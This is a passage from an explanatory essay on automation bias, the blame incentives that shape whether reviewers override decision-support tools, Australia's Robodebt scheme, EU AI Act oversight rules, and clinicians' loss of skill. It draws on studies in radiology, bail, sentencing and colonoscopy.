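The physicians also rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer. In 48 cases, a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. Still, the physicians were checking the citations, and doing so misled many of them. Reading sources that the tool selected is a poor way to catch errors those sources seem to support, so d in the formula is low for those errors.

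Tools other than language models also have this effect. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez recounts, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. No hospital would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens at work.

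Those were errors of commission. An eye-tracking study of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, also in Sánchez's review, examined errors of omission. On cancers that the software had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with such cases, but if the finding holds in practice, a missing alert can do as much harm as a wrong one.

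People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A tool may still do more damage than a mistaken colleague, because it can give the same wrong advice to every doctor who uses it.

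### Too much trust and too little

Reviewers can also reject a tool that is right. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people prefer their own judgement despite evidence that the tool is more reliable. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Too much trust in a tool contributed to two accidents in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and three people died. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute those accidents partly to a faulty decision aid and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

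Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore lead staff who were inclined to reject its advice to rely on it too much instead.

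In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust matched the quality of the advice more closely than the public's did. The researchers think military training and teaching about AI helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. In both experiments, participants made a few judgements in a survey, with no lives at stake and no long shift. Knowledge may help people decide how far to trust a tool without helping them keep watching it, which could explain why these results are more encouraging than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training.

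Clinicians also get diagnoses wrong when they trust the tool too little. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnosis from an image of the ear differed from the AI recommendation in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they then accepted the recommendation, but in only 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it. Across all assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI output and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses.

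Some reviewers do distinguish good advice from bad. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse need investigating. A tool gave each report a risk score, and some of the scores on the workers' screens were wrong. The workers were more likely to override the tool when its score was wrong than when it was right. A larger share of the reports they passed on also led to services for the family after the tool arrived, according to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. (That is an imperfect sign of better decisions, since families do not always get the services they need.)

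The call workers may have succeeded partly because they had listened to the caller and so had evidence that did not come from the tool. By the time the score appeared, they had already done much of the work of checking it. They also had real freedom to disagree with the tool, a point emphasised in the summary.

### Better than the person, worse than the tool

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small gap. Adding the AI system improved results when people were the better of the two, but adding people made results worse when the AI system was better. A plausible explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to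 ignore advice about it.

A person working with a tool can outperform an unaided person and still do worse than the tool alone, so adding a reviewer to a very accurate tool can introduce errors. In a randomised trial from the GPT-4 era, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Sánchez reports that the physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. However, the model worked from case descriptions that someone had already written, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and what to examine, so its score doesn't show how it would perform in a hospital without a doctor.

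*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial with better results, by Everett and colleagues (2026). Physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion first or used it as a second opinion, but physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI system alone.

A Swedish trial provides the best evidence that a tool can help despite automation bias. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI support. The software sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

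If radiologists were missing what the software missed, more cancers would surface between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that chance could explain. Reading workload fell by 44% in the trial's other analyses, which Sánchez summarises, so radiologists saved time without missing more cancers.

The Swedish radiologists were presumably as prone to automation bias as anyone else, yet the programme still had better results overall. This is compatible with the eye-tracking study. Suppose the software misses one cancer in five, and radiologists' detection of those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did for the British readers. Overall detection would fall by 6.4 points, but an 8-point gain in detecting the other four-fifths of cancers would offset that. With a larger gain, women would be better off on average, even though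 those whose cancers the software missed would be worse off than before.

The trial tested one AI system in one country and did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, so it cannot show how radiologists behave after a decade with the software. Two other prospective studies in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found smaller gains. In a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists without it.

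There is less evidence about language models in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real consultations, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. This is reassuring about copying, but the two sets could still look similar if doctors had followed a serious error in a few cases.

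### Keeping reviewers alert

An organisation can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the tool's. Studies with human users have found that this reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The German screening alert described earlier works this way. Because the reviewer has already judged the case, noticing a disagreement takes almost no extra effort. But the method saves little time, and saving time is often why the organisation bought the tool. It also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will stick to a correct judgement. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

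A second method is to plant known errors in the tool's output and record which ones reviewers catch. Airport X-ray machines do something similar by adding images of weapons to scans of passengers' bags. In the example above, reviewers stopped checking a tool that was wrong in 1% of cases. Planting errors in another 1% raises the error rate they face to 2%, which makes checking worth the effort again, provided that missing a planted error is as bad for them as missing a real one. They also catch 80% of the real errors, so 0.2% of cases end up wrong instead of 1%. Someone must remove the planted errors that reviewers miss before those errors reach a patient or a claimant.

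Planted errors also let the organisation measure what share of them reviewers catch, because it knows how many it planted. That rate will be misleadingly high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the tool's real mistakes. The evidence that planting errors keeps people alert is mostly indirect. In the 1993 experiment, people watched more closely when the routine's reliability kept changing. Handing control back to the operator from time to time also prevents complacency, a finding that *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats as well established. An office could do the same by hiding the tool's output on a random tenth of its cases. But the radiologists in the 2023 experiment saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 scans and still followed many of them. Frequent errors may do little to keep reviewers alert unless someone tells them which ones they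 missed.

Software makers often add explanations, but these can backfire. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the tool's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A box around a suspicious spot on a scan is much easier to check than a fluent paragraph arguing for a diagnosis. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors.

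Showing the tool's uncertainty can direct reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the tool with a 1% error rate handles 100 cases, and a warning light marks ten of them. If 8% of the marked cases are wrong, the other 90 contain only 0.2 errors on average. Checking the ten is clearly worthwhile. It leaves an average of 0.36 errors across all 100 cases, slightly fewer than the 0.4 left when reviewers checked every case from the worse tool, with a tenth of the work.

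Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians, assigned at random, also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

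The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The lights would also fail on any error that all three models missed. As with the German "normal" tag, a doctor who has seen several hundred correct green lights may stop reading the cases behind them. The trial gave each doctor only six cases, too few to reveal this effect.

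## Who is blamed when a reviewer follows or overrides the tool

A reviewer who checks a case and suspects that the tool is wrong must then decide whether to override it, and that decision depends partly on who will be blamed if it turns out badly. The checking formula above included blame in L, the reviewer's own loss from a missed error. But a reviewer can also be blamed for overriding a tool that was right, and the two mistakes rarely attract the same amount of blame.

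Suppose a benefits officer overrides a fraud score and pays a claim that turns out to be fraudulent. The file records the score and the name of the officer who went against it. If the officer had instead followed a wrong score and stopped an honest claim, the file would show that they used the approved tool as instructed. Managers would probably take the mistake up with the supplier if it came out, but nobody would learn of it if the claimant never appealed.

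The table below uses invented amounts of blame. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the tool gets 10 units of blame. A reviewer who wrongly follows it gets only 2, because the supplier and the manager who bought the tool share the blame.

| Reviewer's choice | Blame if the tool is right | Blame if the tool is wrong | Average blame if the tool is 70% likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
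| Override | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |

A reviewer is safer from blame following the tool unless they are more than 83% sure it is wrong. If wrongly following the tool and wrongly overriding it do equal harm to claimants, the reviewer ought to override whenever they are more than 50% sure. Between 50% and 83%, a self-protective reviewer therefore signs decisions they believe are wrong. Unlike in automation bias, the reviewer has checked the case and reached the right conclusion, so training them to spot more errors would not help much. An employer can also directly make overriding riskier for reviewers, as NaviHealth did with its length-of-stay targets.

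If the 2 and the 10 are swapped, the reviewer ignores good advice instead. A doctor who withholds a standard treatment because a tool advises against it may have to explain why in court if the patient dies. A doctor who ignores the tool and gives the standard treatment faces much less legal risk. With the numbers swapped, the doctor is safer rejecting the advice whenever there is more than a 17% chance that it is wrong, so the doctor would ignore a tool that was right four times in five.

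People blame a reviewer less for a decision they regard as normal. An official recommendation can change which decision they regard as normal, and there is some evidence from American courts about the effects of that change.

### Judges and the cost of leniency

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must post bail to leave jail before trial. If the judge requires no bail and the defendant commits a crime, the mistake is public. But when a defendant stays in jail because they cannot pay, nobody finds out whether they would have committed a crime if released.

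In Kentucky, court officers used a points checklist to predict whether each defendant would miss court or be rearrested. They could then tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. About 90% of cases were low or moderate, yet before June 2011 judges released only 32% of defendants without money bail. Judges would behave this way if they were blamed only for releasing people who then missed court or were rearrested, but some may have thought that a moderate risk justified bail.

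In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature began recommending release without money bail in all low-risk and moderate-risk cases, but the checklist stayed the same. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to test two explanations of how such a recommendation works. If it only informs judges about risk, it should have changed nothing, because they already had the risk levels. If it makes a mistake less damaging for a judge who followed it, leniency should have risen in the low-risk and moderate-risk cases but not in the high-risk ones, which came with no recommendation.

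Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, compared with the trend in high-risk cases. Some of that rise may have come from another change in the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased leniency by 30–40% in cases just below the high-risk cutoff. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk must have been obvious without a checklist.

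Albright thinks the legislature gave judges cover from blame. Judges in New York seem to have wanted the same during that state's bail reforms, when they routinely announced that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But the Kentucky figures also fit other explanations. Some judges may have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing, and court records do not show which.

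*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines sentencing in Virginia, where judges began receiving risk scores statewide in the early 2000s. For people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences, a low score meant a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet. Defendants who just qualified for the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges clearly paid attention to the recommendation, but fewer than half of the defendants with a tick received an alternative punishment.

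Overall, the scores did not reduce incarceration for these offences, and the researchers found no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high risk. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by 4. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so many of these overrides probably reflected disagreement about what sentences are for and had little to do with blame or poor judgement.

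Virginia used a separate tool for sex offenders. A high score raised the recommended maximum sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%, while a low score left the recommendation unchanged. Sentences nevertheless fell on average after courts adopted the tool. In interviews, many judges said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have acted as a "political shield" for leniency. They also consider whether the scores persuaded judges that these offenders were less dangerous than the judges had thought, but their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

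A recommendation is unlikely to transform the courts in either state. In a brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the tools had barely changed incarceration and that judges varied widely in how they used them.

Protecting reviewers from blame for overrides would not automatically improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges did no better than chance. Encouraging all overrides would therefore mostly lead to worse decisions. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that it lacked, so a court that punished all overrides would lose their good judgement.

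### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation instead of the nearest person.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when the correct response was to lower it. The plane hit the sea just over four minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and gave less attention to the sensors, which Airbus knew could freeze and had begun replacing on that model,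 and to the controls, which did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Elish does not deny that the pilots made a fatal mistake, but objects that aviation had moved most of the control to software while leaving all of the responsibility with the pilot.

The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Elish concludes that operators are more likely to take the blame when an accident immediately becomes big news and they could, at least in theory, have prevented it. Reviewers of decision-support tools could nearly always have prevented the accident, at least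 in theory, by refusing to sign.

After the Uber crash described earlier, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. Elish chose such cases to illustrate a pattern, mostly in American news coverage, so they cannot show how common it is.

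Elish's argument seems to conflict with the payoff table, in which following the tool protects the reviewer. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) suggests how both could be true. Mock jurors read about a radiologist whose patient sued over a missed brain bleed. When AI software had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had rejected the finding, about 73% sided with the patient. When the software had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, compared with 56% when there was no software, a difference that could be due to chance.

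These jurors blamed the radiologist heavily for wrongly overriding the software, but agreeing with software that was also wrong reduced the blame little or not at all. A reviewer who fears a lawsuit therefore has good reason to agree with the tool, but may still be blamed when it is wrong. Real juries hear from lawyers and experts and argue among themselves, so the percentages may be different in an actual trial.

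### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a well-documented example of how blame can move away from the people who chose a system. The scheme used no machine learning, only simple automation whose central calculation was a division. For much of that period it also did not fit the definition of a decision-support tool, because the online version raised many debts that no official had reviewed. But a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 government documents about it, and few AI systems have been examined so closely.

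Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the period and treated the result as fortnightly earnings. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits. Averaging would record earnings of A$500 in every fortnight, including those when they had no work, and create a debt they did not owe.

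The tax data had been available for years, but staff had used it only as a reason to look into a case. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, and each recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system, according to the commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

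The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy behind it. The table draws on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023).

| Person | Responsibility | What the commission found |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services, who took the proposal to cabinet in 2015 | Knew of advice that the law would have to change, and allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the final proposal called for no change |
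| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services until September 2017 | Knew that the proposal was misleading and stayed silent |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy head of Social Services | Withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government |
| The chief lawyer of Human Services | Legal advice to the department's leaders | Failed to warn them in writing that the legal case for averaging was weak |
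| Alan Tudge | Minister for Human Services from February 2016 | Ordered no comprehensive review, even after learning of two suicides that relatives linked to the scheme |

Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

Officials had warnings about averaging before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and Human Services found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amounts. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them, so it could have expected to use averaging on most people. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her superiors in early 2016 and wrote to Campbell a year later. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

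In March 2017 a tribunal ruled in one case that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal, and kept using averaging on everyone else. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish such decisions. In August 2018 outside solicitors also advised that the practice was unlawful, but Social Services left the advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it settled a court case it expected to lose. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

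The commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of legal basis. The case is therefore limited as evidence of structural risk, since several people would have prevented much of the harm by telling the truth. But the commission also described a department under intense pressure to deliver savings, where staff feared giving superiors bad news. A lawyer who put the problem in writing would have made it hard for executives to explain why they carried on. In terms of the payoff table, objecting had serious and immediate consequences, while going along with the scheme had few until the inquiry began.

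The nearest humans in this case were the benefit recipients. Ministers and officials maintained that the department used averaging only as a last resort, after people had failed to provide better information. This made a wrong debt look like the debtor's fault. An organisation that uses machine learning could shift blame in the same way by pointing to a right of appeal or a reviewer's signature, and outsiders would find its calculations much harder to check than the simple division used in averaging.

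The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a law requiring agencies that automate decisions to offer a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also called for a public body with the power to audit such systems, and better ways for frontline staff like Taylor to report problems.

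### Rules that put a person in charge

In early 2017, after weeks of public criticism, Tudge had staff carry out a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. The commission accepted that he partly wanted to improve the scheme, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image. The department kept using averaging, the real problem, for more than two years.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies, the legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, because they follow bad advice, override good advice, and are poor at telling the two apart. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse by providing false reassurance. An agency can answer objections to a flawed tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, then blame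 that person if the tool causes harm. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from a secret formula at sentencing, partly because the score would not determine the sentence.

Green would require an agency, before it adopts a tool, to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could reject it. This would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the tool, who also have the most control over it.

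The evidence in the previous section supports Green's first step, but not completely. The call workers in Allegheny County did distinguish good scores from bad, which is the kind of oversight Green doubts. That is a reason to test oversight in each setting, as Green proposes. But testing costs money and takes time, and people keep making their own mistakes while a useful tool awaits approval. A rule that required proof that new tools work, but no such proof for existing practice, would sometimes keep the worse of the two in use.

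Robodebt poses a harder problem for Green's proposal because it shows that institutional oversight can also provide false reassurance. The scheme went through cabinet, and the Ombudsman reported in 2017 that its rules accurately reflected the law, but officials had misled both. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Green's approach would have worked better only if the agency had been forced to publish its evidence, including the 95% figure and the lawyers' advice.

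The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly relies on the kind of oversight that Green criticises. Its "high-risk" category includes many tools for courts, welfare agencies and lenders. Article 14 requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

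Article 14 is an advance because few laws mention automation bias. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias, so making reviewers aware of it is a weak remedy. The article sets no minimum share of the tool's errors that reviewers must catch. It also lets reviewers override the tool without protecting those who do so in good faith, so a reviewer facing the blame shown in the payoff table would still be safer agreeing with the tool.

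Other parts of the Act may compensate for some of this. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, analysed a draft and described Article 9 as a backup to specific requirements such as human oversight. Lawmakers assumed that some risks would remain after a company met those requirements, and Article 9 makes the company identify those risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. A company could reasonably include over-reliance among them, but the company has little influence over whom a hospital or welfare office disciplines after a mistake.

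The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as credit, welfare and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. New EU product liability rules apply sooner, from 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by defective software can seek compensation from its maker. That could move some of the blame away from the reviewer, but the rules cover harms such as injury and property damage, not a wrongly refused loan.

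An organisation can change how it assigns blame without waiting for the law. In Kentucky, judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, which made agreement easier as well as safer. An office could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, and judge reviewers by whether those reasons were sound given what they knew at the time. If that reduced the blame for a reasonable but wrong override from 10 to 2, reviewers would be safer overriding whenever they thought the tool was more likely wrong than right. The office should also track the outcomes of each reviewer's overrides where it can, because the Angelova study suggests that some reviewers deserve much more freedom to disagree than others.

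## Loss of skill among the people who check

A reviewer who has time to check and will not be punished for an override must still be able to recognise when the tool is wrong. People mostly learn to do this by doing the work themselves, and the tool takes over much of that work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Engineers automated what they could and left people the rest, including stepping in when the system failed.

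An operator who has mostly watched the controls for months is out of practice at using them. They may overcorrect and set the process swinging, and they cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own adjustments. Emergencies require more skill than routine operation, so the lack of practice matters most then. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would never have those skills.

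Reliance on decision-support tools and loss of skill can reinforce each other. A radiologist who relies on the software reads fewer scans unaided and so gets worse at catching its errors. With fewer errors caught, the software seems more reliable and the radiologist's own judgement less so, which is a reason to rely on the software more. Paying closer attention, which can correct complacency, may not help a reviewer who has lost the skill to spot the errors.

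### Experts, newcomers and organisations

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool. Of the harms to skill that can come from such reliance, *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest to fix in principle, because the expert can resume the old practice. It is also the easiest to notice, because the expert's performance falls from a known level.

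A newcomer who starts with the tool has no earlier skill to lose. Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, argued in the Guardian that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may relearn it, but one who never learned may not be able to. As 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026) summarises their argument, trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses and learned from the ones they missed, whereas a chatbot now gives them a nearly perfect list.

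Experiments support the worry about newcomers. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group scored 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People got better results while they had AI help, but once it was removed they did worse and gave up more often. These trials tested only short exposure to AI, so they don't show its effects over years of training.

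A tool can also improve its users' skills. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, people practised robot-assisted stitching of kidney wounds while a system showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still outperformed the control group when they worked without the guidance. That system was designed to demonstrate a technique, whereas a diagnostic tool usually supplies the answer.

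Organisations can lose skills as well. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. After they lost access to it, they could not remember how to do several routine tasks. Even if each remaining employee keeps their skills, an office may have cut the jobs of people who knew the manual procedure, or thrown away the forms, and retraining individuals would not restore those jobs or forms.

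### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

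Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

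| Period | Software | Examinations | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, though the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 points. The rate fell at all four centres.

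Whether the software was on depended on the date, but patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and other things changed between them. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were slightly younger, which lowers the rate. Adjusting for sex and for being over 60 barely changed the result. However, 37% of the examinations had no recorded reason, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

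The change in workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine people from the waiting list. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors might have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Even with the software on, the detection rate was lower than before its introduction. That could mean the software only partly made up for a loss of skill, but busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered detection rates both with and without the software.

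*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths declined significantly, which it describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per examination also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, though with more statistical noise. Advanced growths were so rare that the study could have missed a drop of nearly half.

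Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the fall occurred because doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less when they used such software, which suggests that they were waiting for it to mark something. Lack of practice is not a very convincing explanation. The doctors lost the screening work in the second period, but they still did 648 unaided diagnostic examinations, not many fewer than the 795 in the first. Experts with decades of experience also seem unlikely to forget how to find adenomas in three months.

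Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, explain the finding as "skill reallocation". Doctors may give less attention to spotting growths and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They consider this harmful only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the software is missing or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say the study was meant to generate hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

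### Studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The study measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 examinations.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
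|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, as one might expect from chance. But the experienced group's result is compatible with a fall of about 5 points. The inexperienced doctors should have improved over the roughly two-year study even without the software, so an unchanged rate could mean they learned less than they otherwise would have. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

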